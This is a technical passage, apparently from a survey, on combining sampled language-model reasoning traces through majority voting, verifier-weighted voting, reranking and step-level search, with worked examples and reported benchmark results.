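Suppose a verifier passes 80% of correct traces and 30% of wrong ones, with q = 0.4 and m = 3. A pass has weight log(0.8/0.3) + log(0.4 × 2/0.6), or +1.27. A fail has weight log(0.2/0.7) + log(0.4 × 2/0.6), or −0.97. In a sample of seven traces, answer A has two passes, and answer B has one pass and four fails. No trace reaches the third candidate, C.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
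|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 2 | 5 | B |
| Highest score | pass | pass | tie |
| Sum of raw scores (pass 0.9, fail 0.3) | 1.8 | 2.1 | B |
| Sum of calibrated scores (pass 0.64, fail 0.16) | 1.28 | 1.28 | tie |
| Sum of log-odds weights | +2.54 | −2.59 | A |

Under the assumptions of the derivation, A is right with probability 92%, C with 7% and B with 0.5%. B is less likely than C, even though C has a total of zero because no trace reached it. If B were right, about 80% of its traces should pass, but four out of five failed.

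Calibrating the scores before adding them produces only a tie, and one more failed trace for B would make B the winner. When probabilities are summed, a failed check can't count against an answer, because every trace raises the answer's total, even one that almost certainly contains a mistake.

### Kuang and colleagues' experiment

Kuang and colleagues tested calibrated weights with seven step verifiers and five generators of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They sampled 32 traces for each problem in the MATH training set and 112 for each problem in MATH-500. For each of the 35 generator-verifier pairs, they fitted the weights on 1,000 labelled MATH problems or 100 labelled MATH-500 problems, and tested them on other problems.

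One version estimates every part of the theorem's formula. It smooths the scores of correct traces into one distribution and those of incorrect traces into another, and estimates q for each new question from the average calibrated score of its traces. Two simpler versions replace the formula with log[s/(1 − s)] − log[b/(1 − b)] or s − b, where s is the raw score. In both, b is the constant that gives the highest accuracy on the labelled problems, and any trace that scores below b gets a negative weight.

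The table shows the percentage of MATH problems solved with 32 traces, averaged over the five generators.

| Step verifier | Majority voting | Highest score | Raw weights | Estimated formula | Log-odds with fitted b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
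| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 65.9 |

(Majority voting ignores the verifier, so the 59.2 in the last row suggests that two of the generators had different traces there.)

Log-odds voting with a fitted b matched the accuracy of raw weights using, on average over all 35 combinations, 37.1% of the compute on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500. These savings are large partly because accuracy rises slowly with more traces. With 112 traces on MATH-500, switching from raw weights to fitted log-odds changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.4 points, depending on the verifier.

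The method also helped somewhat outside mathematics. With 16 traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, log-odds voting scored 58.8% and raw weights scored 57.7%. When Kuang and colleagues fitted b on one subject and tested it on the others, the advantage was 0.6 points.

Although the estimated formula follows the theorem most closely, it did no better than raw weights for three of the five verifiers in the table. Kuang and colleagues traced this to differences between questions. For most verifiers, the estimate of q was off by more than 0.2 on average, and the best weight for a given score varied widely from question to question. They then replaced the verifier's scores with artificial ones, using the same two distributions for every question, one for correct traces and one for incorrect traces. With these scores, the estimated formula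 got 57.1%, compared with 55.8% for fitted log-odds and 54.9% for raw weights. The formula works when the score distributions are the same for every question, as it assumes, but real score distributions vary. A single fitted constant is cruder but less sensitive to the resulting errors.

### Negative weights

To see what ideal weights would look like, Kuang and colleagues also estimated the formula for individual questions, using the correct answers. Low scores consistently got negative weights. Results from the practical linear version support the same conclusion. Its best b was above zero for every generator, even though the search allowed negative values, which would have made every weight positive. The best b was also above zero for the log-odds version, but this isn't informative because the search only considered values from 0 to 1.

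A failed check should count less the more often correct traces fail it. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a trace by turning its reasoning into a program, changing the question, and comparing the program's result with the model's new answer. The two can disagree because the program doesn't follow the trace or because the model got the new question wrong, and the model was right on only 28.6% of the changed questions. A disagreement was therefore 1.84 times as likely for a wrong trace as for a correct one. The method can promote an answer when a check passes but never demotes one when a check fails.

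In the theorem's terms, such a failure subtracts log 1.84, or 0.61, from a trace's weight. With m = 3, the resulting weight is −0.32 if q = 0.4 and +0.49 if q = 0.6, so a trace from a better model should still count in favour of its answer after failing this check. Ignoring failures discards some evidence but is a reasonable precaution when the ratio is this close to 1 and q is uncertain.

A high score should sometimes count against an answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted a combination of six confidence signals to Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The fitted weight on the probability of the answer's tokens was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. The answer is usually settled by the end of the trace, so its probability may mostly measure how firmly it is settled. Even the sign of a weight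 may therefore need to be fitted separately for each model and each way of using it.

### Why traces from one model share errors

The theorem multiplies probabilities as if the traces were independent given the right answer. For any one question they nearly are, because the program draws each trace separately. Bay and Yearick compared five sampling sessions on each MATH-500 problem and found a correlation of only about 0.0007 between attempts at the same problem. But whoever chooses the answer doesn't know how often the model gets this question right, or which mistake it tends to make. All the traces reflect these tendencies, so each one is evidence about the next.

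If the traces for a question always reached the same answer, right or wrong, ten would be no more reliable than one. The theorem would still multiply their odds, as Weaver's formula does for verifiers with duplicate outputs.

Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, measured how little repeated samples can add. On 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems, a single sample from GPT-4o-mini was right 64.1% of the time. More than half of 17 samples were right only 63.9% of the time. If each sample had an independent 64.1% chance on every question, this figure would be about 89%. (An ordinary vote is less demanding, because the right answer can win without a majority.)

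Shu also looked at groups of seven samples that split four to three between right and wrong answers, in either direction. On these questions, another sample from the same model was right only 44% of the time, compared with 65% overall. A model's average accuracy therefore overstates the value of an extra vote when that vote could change the result.

### Differences in difficulty and shared wrong answers

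Differences in difficulty make the traces dependent, but they don't necessarily change which answer should win. Ai and colleagues give each question an ease α and each voter an ability β, and set the log-odds weight of a voter's answer to αβ. The weights are all larger on an easy question than on a hard one, but multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the winner. The best rule can therefore weight answers by β without knowing α. The confidence in the winner does depend on α and can be badly wrong.

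This argument assumes that errors fall evenly on the wrong answers. Ai and colleagues shuffle the options so that each wrong label is equally likely on average, but a tempting wrong option is still tempting under a new letter, and several voters can choose it. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option, majority voting got 17.2% right. Log-odds weights, using model accuracies estimated from how often the models agreed, got 24.8%. The improvement came from differences in accuracy between models. Traces from one model have no such differences unless a verifier can identify the better ones.

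Althoubi tested the assumption that errors are evenly spread by measuring how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. The experiment used the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, each with reasoning switched on and off, and took eight answers per problem. The problems included graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

| Benchmark | If errors were even | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
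|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MATH-500 (open answers) | – | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Wrong answers matched each other far more often than the theorem assumes, and reasoning made this worse in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. But it also made the models wrong less often, so it didn't make voting less useful overall. Althoubi tried seven kinds of confidence weight on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5% of the time, which left little room for improvement with eight traces.

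Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, describe the effect of such coincidences with a "truth margin":

Δ = q − κ(1 − q)

Here κ is the share of wrong traces that end in the most common wrong answer, and Δ is the marginal of the right answer minus the marginal of that wrong answer. With many traces, the right answer wins the vote if Δ is positive, and the most common wrong answer wins if Δ is negative. In the worked case with q = 0.4, Δ is +0.1 if the errors divide evenly between two wrong answers, and −0.1 if five-sixths of the wrong traces end in one answer.

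The log-odds weights change too. Suppose the model reaches B 40% of the time when B is right, but 50% of the time when A is right, because B is a tempting mistake. Ignoring its score, a trace that ends in B has a log-odds of log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, for B over A. The theorem's formula gives +0.29, so each such trace wrongly counts as evidence for B.

### Verifiers with the same blind spots

The scores can share errors as well, especially when the model checks its own work. Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and a different answer from the end. On MMLU-Pro, when the earlier answer was right and the later one wrong, it chose the earlier one only 6.7% of the time. They reported that its confidence in its wrong choices averaged 100.0% across all disagreements. A log-odds rule would give such mistakes very large weights.

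Using a different model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Established methods, including weighting the judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

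Shu suggests that shared errors may explain the negative weights in Kuang and colleagues' results. If a verifier makes the same mistakes as the generator, subtracting its scores could cancel some of the shared bias. Shu tested no step verifier, so this remains a hypothesis, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. Low scores get negative weights even when all errors are independent, because low scores are more common among wrong traces.

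Shu found that a second model can make a close decision worse. When verdicts from GPT-4o-mini replaced single votes in panels of the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on the closest decisions fell by 11.2 points. Those votes recorded only whether each answer was right, which a real system wouldn't know. When GPT-4o-mini voted for its own answer instead, the loss was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. A weak model's wrong answer usually matches no other trace's answer, so it rarely wins.

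### Correcting for overcounted evidence

In the running example, with 12 traces for A, 20 for B and 8 for C, the log-odds rule gives A a total of 25.0 and B a total of 0.5, which implies odds of about 40 billion to one for A over B. A is still the right choice, but these odds are meaningless, because the verifier gave each A trace a score of only 0.80 and those 12 scores may all repeat a single judgement.

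Overcounting the evidence for every answer by the same factor doesn't change the winner. But the evidence for a popular answer may be overcounted by a larger factor, because its traces are more alike or because it has more of them. A rough correction divides the total for an answer with k traces by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their evidence. This is exact for normally distributed evidence with equal correlations. At ρ = 0 it leaves the total unchanged, and at ρ = 1 it gives the average weight.

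Suppose A has two passes and B has five passes and two fails. With the weights from the worked case, B wins by 4.41 to 2.54 if the traces are independent, but A wins by 1.27 to 0.63 if they are perfectly correlated. The winner changes at a ρ of about 0.17. Shu measured correlations of 0.13 to 0.66 between the errors of samples from one model. Part of that correlation arises because some questions are harder than others, so the figures can't simply replace ρ in the formula, but they suggest that realistic dependence is large enough to change the answer.

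## Measured accuracy of the three methods

The best rule depends on how good the verifier is and how often the model's most common answer is wrong. A fair comparison therefore applies all the rules to the same traces. Montgomery and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, on 596 questions from four benchmarks.

### The same 32 traces under each rule

Montgomery and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on mathematics problems with one solution from each of ten models. They left out problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong. They used the Bradley–Terry loss, with a small penalty on the squared scores to keep them centred near zero. This training does not make the scores calibrated probabilities, so the experiment tests weighted voting with imperfect weights.

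The verifier reads only the final write-up. In a separate test, also giving it the long thinking before the write-up lowered accuracy under every rule that uses its scores.

The table shows the percentage of questions each rule answered correctly, averaged over 1,000 random draws of 32 traces per question. The draws came from a pool of 128 sampled traces for each AIME problem and 64 for every other question. LiveBench Math is a benchmark built to limit overlap with training data.

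| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trace | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Reranking | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Most of the improvement came from drawing more traces. On AIME 2025, majority voting added 14.7 points to the accuracy of a single trace, and weighting the votes added another 2.2. Reranking was less accurate than majority voting on all three mathematics benchmarks, although the same scores improved the vote when used as weights. The verifier was trained only on mathematics, but weighting still added 1.5 points on GPQA's science questions.

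The 95% confidence intervals are at most 0.6 points either way, but they only measure variation between draws. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a lead of 2.2 points is about two-thirds of a problem, and another 30 problems could easily give a different lead. Weighted voting beat majority voting on all four benchmarks, which is more convincing.

The ranking also held for other numbers of traces. With four traces on AIME 2024, weighted voting and pessimistic verification reached 79.7%, 3.7 points above majority voting. As the number of traces grew, the accuracy of reranking soon levelled off and then declined, as expected with an imperfect verifier. Montgomery and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller generators, down to 1.5 billion parameters.

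### Pessimistic verification

Pessimistic verification, which Shi and Jin introduced with a generative verifier called Heimdall, gives each answer a the value

(average score of the traces ending in a) − α ln N / (n_a + 1)

where n_a is the number of traces that end in a. The method returns the answer with the highest value. At α = 0 this is the answer with the highest average score, and as α grows without limit the rule becomes majority voting. Montgomery and colleagues chose α = 0.5 on separate problems. Shi and Jin had used 0.1, and a lower value makes sense with a stronger verifier.

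The penalty is large for answers with few traces. With N = 32 and α = 0.5, it is 0.87 for an answer with one trace, 0.19 for an answer with eight and 0.10 for an answer with 16. An answer with a single trace that scores 0.99 has a value of 0.12, so it ranks below an answer with eight traces that average 0.35. In the running example's sample of 40 traces, A's value is 0.66, B's is 0.23 and C's is about zero.

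This rule averages scores instead of adding them, so it behaves differently from weighted voting in very large samples. The number of traces behind an answer grows in proportion to N, while ln N grows much more slowly, so the penalty shrinks toward zero and the answer with the highest average score wins, however rare it is. This avoids one fault of weighted voting, which can prefer a common answer to a rarer one that is more likely to be right. But a rare wrong answer will also win in a large enough sample if the verifier consistently overrates it. With 32 traces the difference is small, and the two rules were never more than 0.6 points apart in the table.

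### When reranking beats the vote

Kim and colleagues found a different ranking. They drew 64 traces per AIME problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that was right 27.5% of the time with a single trace. Majority voting got 35.9%, lower than every rule that used a verifier. The two smaller verifiers in the table read the generator's internal activations, and the third is the step verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Kim and colleagues also tested two other generators.

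| Generator | Verifier | Reranking | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Two-layer network | 49.0 | 47.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Transformer layer | 46.2 | 47.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7B step verifier | 46.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Two-layer network | 52.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Transformer layer | 45.5 | 52.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Two-layer network | 61.2 | 63.6 |
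| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Transformer layer | 60.5 | 64.9 |

Weighted voting is more accurate in four of the seven comparisons. The results for the two smaller verifiers had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.8 points over five runs, so the gaps of about one point are weak evidence of a real difference. Some of the larger gaps favor weighted voting and others favor the alternative.

Weighted voting did worst with the 7B step verifier, probably because the verifier is poorly calibrated. Park and colleagues found that it scores AIME traces from similar reasoning models much too high. If wrong traces also score close to 1, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to a plain vote, as it was here (38.8% against 35.9%). Overestimation matters less for reranking, which uses only the order of the scores. Recalibrating the verifier or allowing negative weights, as Kuang and colleagues do, could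 improve weighted voting.

Two differences may explain why voting did so much better for Montgomery and colleagues. Their generator was nearly twice as accurate on a single attempt, so its most common answer was presumably right more often. Kim and colleagues trained the two smaller verifiers on traces from the generator whose outputs they would score, whereas Montgomery and colleagues trained one verifier on solutions from ten models.

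### Questions where the majority is wrong

A benchmark average combines questions that a vote gets right with questions where only a verifier can help. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) separates the two groups and uses an unusual verifier.

An inverse reasoning model receives the question and the answer and writes a reasoning trace that connects them. Korman built one mainly to produce training data, following the latent-variable approach of TRICE. When the model is used as a verifier, a program gives it the question and a sampled answer, then calculates the average log-probability per token it assigns to the trace that led to that answer. This takes one pass over the text and doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

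If a trace fully determines its answer, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of the trace given the answer as p(z|x)/m(a|x). Among equally probable traces, this ratio is lower for those with more popular answers. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so any information about correctness has to come from how the inverse model was trained. Korman trained it to reproduce only traces that had reached the known right answer. A second loss term applied whenever the average log-probability of a question's correct traces did not exceed that of its incorrect traces by at least 1.

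The generator and the inverse model were both versions of Qwen3-0.6B. Korman tested them on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each question had 32 traces. Korman counted only questions with both correct and incorrect traces, because otherwise every method gives the same result. The last three columns show the percentage of questions on which each method chose a correct trace or answer.

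| Questions | Number | Inverse model | Majority voting | Random trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, most traces correct | 2,096 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 81.6 |
| Countdown, most traces wrong | 1,387 | 92.9 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K, most traces correct | 331 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 84.8 |
| GSM8K, most traces wrong | 141 | 38.3 | 19.3 | 21.7 |

Voting was nearly perfect when most traces were correct, so the verifier could improve accuracy very little. When most traces were wrong, the verifier at least roughly doubled the accuracy of the vote. In this second group, voting on Countdown was about twice as accurate as choosing at random, although Korman describes it as necessarily no better. The wrong expressions were evidently varied enough for the right answer to get the most votes without a majority.

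On GSM8K, reranking with the inverse model got 76.5% and voting got 75.4%, a difference within the noise. Reranking gained about 27 questions where most traces were wrong and lost about 23 where most were right. On Countdown, reranking got 96.9% and voting got 75.3%, but arithmetic is enough to check a Countdown answer, so a learned verifier isn't needed. Korman also suggests that a Countdown answer, which is an expression, reveals more of the solution than a single number does. GSM8K is therefore the more informative test for problems that need a verifier. Picking the shortest trace got 86.9% on Countdown, better than voting, but only 69.9% on GSM8K.

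Korman didn't test weighted voting, which might keep more of the vote's correct answers in the first group while gaining some in the second. The inverse model's scores are negative log-probabilities per token, so one would first have to convert them to probabilities of being correct.

The verifier also allowed a program to stop early by returning the first trace whose score passed a threshold, whereas voting requires several traces to agree. With about two traces per question on GSM8K, the threshold rule got 74.7% and a vote with early stopping got 69.4%. With about four traces, the two were nearly equal, at 75.2% and 74.6%.

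### A few traces on a phone

Phones have little memory and power, so samples are often small. The time needed to read the model's parameters from memory usually limits how fast a phone can generate text. Several traces can share each read, so generating them in parallel takes only slightly longer than generating one. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm tested weighted voting for phones in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*.

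A separate verifier would take up too much memory, so they added a single linear layer to the generator. After each trace, the program appends a short prompt asking whether the solution is correct, and the new layer converts the model's activations at the last token into a score between 0 and 1. The model can reuse what it computed while writing the trace, so the check takes about as much compute as generating one extra token. They trained the layer with a cross-entropy loss on 16 responses to each of about 7,300 MATH problems and tested it on MATH-500 with a 4-bit quantized version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

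| Traces | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Weighted voting | 69.9 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Majority voting with two traces is no more accurate than using one, because the traces either agree or tie, and breaking a tie at random is right as often as a single trace. Breaking ties with a verifier adds 2.7 points. With two traces, weighted voting always picks the same answer as reranking, because the larger weight wins whenever the answers differ. By eight traces, the verifier's advantage over majority voting has shrunk to 0.7 points, about one standard deviation between draws. This standard deviation is probably too low, because all the draws came from a pool of 16 traces per problem and so overlapped heavily.

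### More traces or more checking

Comparing rules at the same N favours expensive verifiers, because the computation they use could have gone into more traces. This matters most for generative verifiers, which may write several critiques of each solution. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses of a budget. If a model writes S solutions and V critiques of each, and a critique is λ times as long as a solution, the computation is proportional to

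S(1 + λV)

Majority voting uses no critiques (V = 0). In the main experiment, each solution had 32 critiques (V = 32) and each critique took twice as much compute as a solution (λ = 2), so one solution with its critiques took as much compute as 65 solutions. The compute needed for 256 votes is therefore enough for fewer than four solutions with critiques.

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, reranking by critiques needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting to reach the same accuracy. But it took 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best accuracy by 3.8%. The table also gives these multiples for the other models and benchmarks.

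| Generator and benchmark | Computation to match voting | Computation for the gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly 100% |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, followed the same pattern as the others. The small gains are uncertain because Singhi and colleagues used only 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The main exception is the last row, where critiques almost doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. That model rarely solves an AIME problem, so its most common answer is usually wrong. Within MATH, gains were also larger on harder problems.

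Once the compute budget is large enough to make critiques worthwhile, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of critiques per solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as the 0.57 power of the budget, and the best number of critiques per solution as the 0.39 power. With ten times the compute, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

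Singhi and colleagues always returned the solution with the highest average verdict and didn't combine the verdicts with a vote. Montgomery and colleagues partly addressed this by applying pessimistic verification to both Heimdall's critiques and their small verifier's scores. The table shows how long each step takes on one Nvidia H100 processor for 32 traces per AIME 2025 problem.

| Step | Computation (floating-point operations) | Time |
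|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10^16 | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring them with the small verifier | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.7 seconds |
| Writing one critique of each | 3.1 × 10^16 | – |
| Writing two critiques of each | – | 3,424 seconds |

The small verifier adds only 0.1% to the time, less than its 2% share of the computation, because it doesn't generate text token by token. It gave higher accuracy than Heimdall's best setting, two critiques per solution, at budgets below 2.2 × 10^16 operations or 22.5 minutes per problem. Either budget is enough to write and score roughly 30 to 35 traces. With larger budgets, additional traces helped less and Heimdall gave higher accuracy.

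Montgomery and colleagues' small verifier had its largest lead over Heimdall, 15.3 points, at a budget of 13.8 minutes. The comparison at that budget is lopsided because, by their timings, Heimdall can produce only one solution and two critiques of it, which leaves it no other solution to choose, while the small verifier has time for about 16 traces. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall can choose among four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points.

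A larger verifier may still be worth using in some cases. *OPV* describes a 32-billion-parameter verifier that checks a condensed version of the trace step by step. The verifier raised the same generator's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.2% to 73.3%, a gain of 18.1 points. Pessimistic verification with the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier gained 17.2 points over a single trace. The budgets and sampling differ, so the comparison is rough, but the larger verifier's advantage doesn't look big.

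### Stronger models and tasks without short answers

Montgomery et al. and Kim et al. compared all three rules using only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Korman's generator had 0.6 billion parameters, and the phone study's had 7 billion. These results may not hold for the strongest current models. Differences between the rules are also hard to measure on competition mathematics with such models, because a plain vote with the open model gpt-oss-120b already scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 in tests by Fu et al.

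For stronger models, much of the recent evidence comes from agents, which use tools over many steps to write code or search the web. Two agents almost never produce the same program, so a plain vote is a random choice and weighted voting is the same as reranking. Accuracy then depends on how much of the coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) a verifier can recover.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 496 tasks in coding, search, reasoning and tool use. More attempts raised the chance that at least one was correct, but the chance that the agent chose a correct one was consistently lower. They call this difference the verification gap. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested and may be better at judging their own work.

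In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix a reported problem in real software, and hidden tests check the result. Accuracy on this benchmark depends heavily on the verifier. In *SWE-World* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter agent solved 55.0% of the tasks with one attempt, and 68.2% when a verifier that predicts a test report for each attempt chose among eight. Two other verifiers, choosing among the same agent's attempts, reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. One stopped improving at about five attempts, and the other's results fluctuated after three.

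Other results on software tasks are more modest. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports that using a verifier to choose among 32 attempts brought gains of up to 7.9% for its smaller agents and 4.5% for its 32-billion-parameter agent, but accuracy remained well below coverage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a verifier that compares attempts in pairs, checking whether each follows the specification, produces the expected output and shows signs of errors. Choosing among three attempts, it added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on the harder SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on a multilingual version. It did better on part of BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, where it recovered about 70% of the difference between a single attempt and a perfect choice among three.

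*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes a confidence score for choosing among such outputs without a verifier. On mathematics and science questions, where answers can be matched, it combines the score with a vote among the traces. The votes depend on each trace's rank because adding raw scores from different confidence measures was unstable.

### The methods side by side

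The costs in the table are for 32 traces from a 32-billion-parameter generator, as measured by Montgomery and colleagues.

| Method | What it needs | Where it wins | Where it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Answers that a program can match | Questions where the right answer is the most common; budgets too small for critiques | Questions with a popular wrong answer; samples of two; code and proofs | The traces alone |
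| Reranking | A verifier that puts the best traces in the right order | Rare right answers; code and proofs; scores that are too high across the board | Large samples with an imperfect verifier | 2% extra with a small verifier, about 155% extra with one critique per trace |
| Weighted voting | Matched answers, and scores whose relative sizes are meaningful | Short answers with a moderately good verifier; small samples, compared with majority voting | Scores that barely separate right from wrong; right answers with very few traces | Same as reranking |
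| Pessimistic verification | Matched answers, scores and a chosen α | Nearly the same questions as weighted voting | Right answers with only one or two traces; very large samples if the verifier overrates a rare wrong answer | Same as reranking |

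## Applying the weights while traces are being written

When correct traces are rare, a sample may contain none, and weighting the finished traces can only choose among wrong answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right half the time if all the earlier ones are right. Only one trace in 1,024 is free of mistakes, so the model writes 10,240 steps on average to get one. A program that could check each step as the model writes it, and redraw the wrong ones, would need about 20 steps.

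Real step verifiers make mistakes, so the actual saving is smaller, but this saving is the reason to apply the weights during generation. The target is still the correctness posterior.

### The ideal next step

Divide a trace into steps z₁, …, z_T, and write z_<t for the steps before step t. Fadeeva and colleagues take V(z_t | z_<t) to be the probability that step t is correct if the earlier steps are, so V(z) is the product of these step scores. The posterior is then proportional to

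Π_t p(z_t | x, z_<t) V(z_t | z_<t)

To find the probability of a particular next step y, keep the earlier steps fixed and add up this product over every way of finishing the trace. The factors for the earlier steps are the same for every candidate, so they cancel:

Pr(next step is y | z_<t, c = 1) ∝ p(y | x, z_<t) × V(y | z_<t) × Q(z_<t, y)

where Q(z_<t, y) = Σ_rest p(rest | x, z_<t, y) V(rest | z_<t, y)

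The first factor is the model's probability of writing the step, and the second is the chance that the step is correct. The third, Q, is the expected correctness of everything the model would write afterwards.

Q matters because a correct step may do little to solve the problem. Suppose the model restates the problem with probability 0.7 and takes a useful step with probability 0.3. The restatement is certain to be correct but leads to a correct solution only 20% of the time. The useful step is correct with probability 0.9 and, if correct, leads to a correct solution 60% of the time. The rule picks the restatement 72% of the time without Q and 46% of the time with it. Fadeeva and colleagues give a real example, an olympiad problem about a sequence in which each term is twice the previous one plus 1. Steps that listed terms scored 1.000, and a search guided only by step scores kept calculating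 terms, up to the 21st, without ever beginning the proof.

Q is a sum over all possible continuations, so it is intractable for the same reason as the original sum over traces. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) also notes that computing Q exactly is intractable and that people learn an approximation instead. Estimating Q by sampling ten continuations for each of five candidate steps would require writing 50 partial traces to choose one step.

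Fadeeva and colleagues therefore sample the continuations in advance, as training data. They generated three traces for each of 10,828 questions, cut each trace after every step, and had the model finish each prefix ten times. They then trained a predictor to estimate the fraction of continuations that reached the right answer. The predictor is a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model that also supplies the step scores, with small trained additions to its last four layers.

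This learned forecast differs slightly from Q, which is conditional on the steps so far being correct. The forecast also reflects the chance that they aren't. A doubtful step therefore lowers both V and the forecast, so the doubt is partly counted twice.

### Beam search

The simplest way to use such scores is beam search. The program generates C possible next steps for each of N partial traces, scores all N × C results, and keeps the top N. Beam search reranks at every step, so it shares reranking's weakness that one inflated score can permanently displace a correct prefix. If a correct prefix survives each cut 95% of the time, it survives ten cuts only about 60% of the time.

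Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a cut with one correct candidate among n. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the correct candidate's quality is higher by Δ. The best wrong score exceeds the wrong candidates' true quality by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This is more than Δ once n exceeds

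1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

which is 2.6 candidates if Δ = σ and 8.4 if Δ = 2σ. Dalal and colleagues interpret this as the largest pool for which search is expected to help. That reading is too strong, because at this size the correct candidate still has the top score about half of the time or more, while a random pick would find it only one time in n.

They tested beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a trained step verifier scored the prefixes, keeping four instead of one raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. When the model's own likelihood was the score, accuracy stayed flat for Qwen and fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. Under their assumptions, noise alone couldn't make search worse than a random choice, so the declines suggest that likelihood sometimes favours the wrong steps.

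### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, replaces the strict cut with a random one. It keeps N partial traces, called particles, and a forecast of each one's chance of becoming a correct trace. Ideally, the forecast is the product of the step scores so far and Q. The program repeats three operations:

1. Extend each particle by one step sampled from the model.
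2. Weight each particle by its new forecast divided by its previous one.
3. Resample by drawing N particles from the current N, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.

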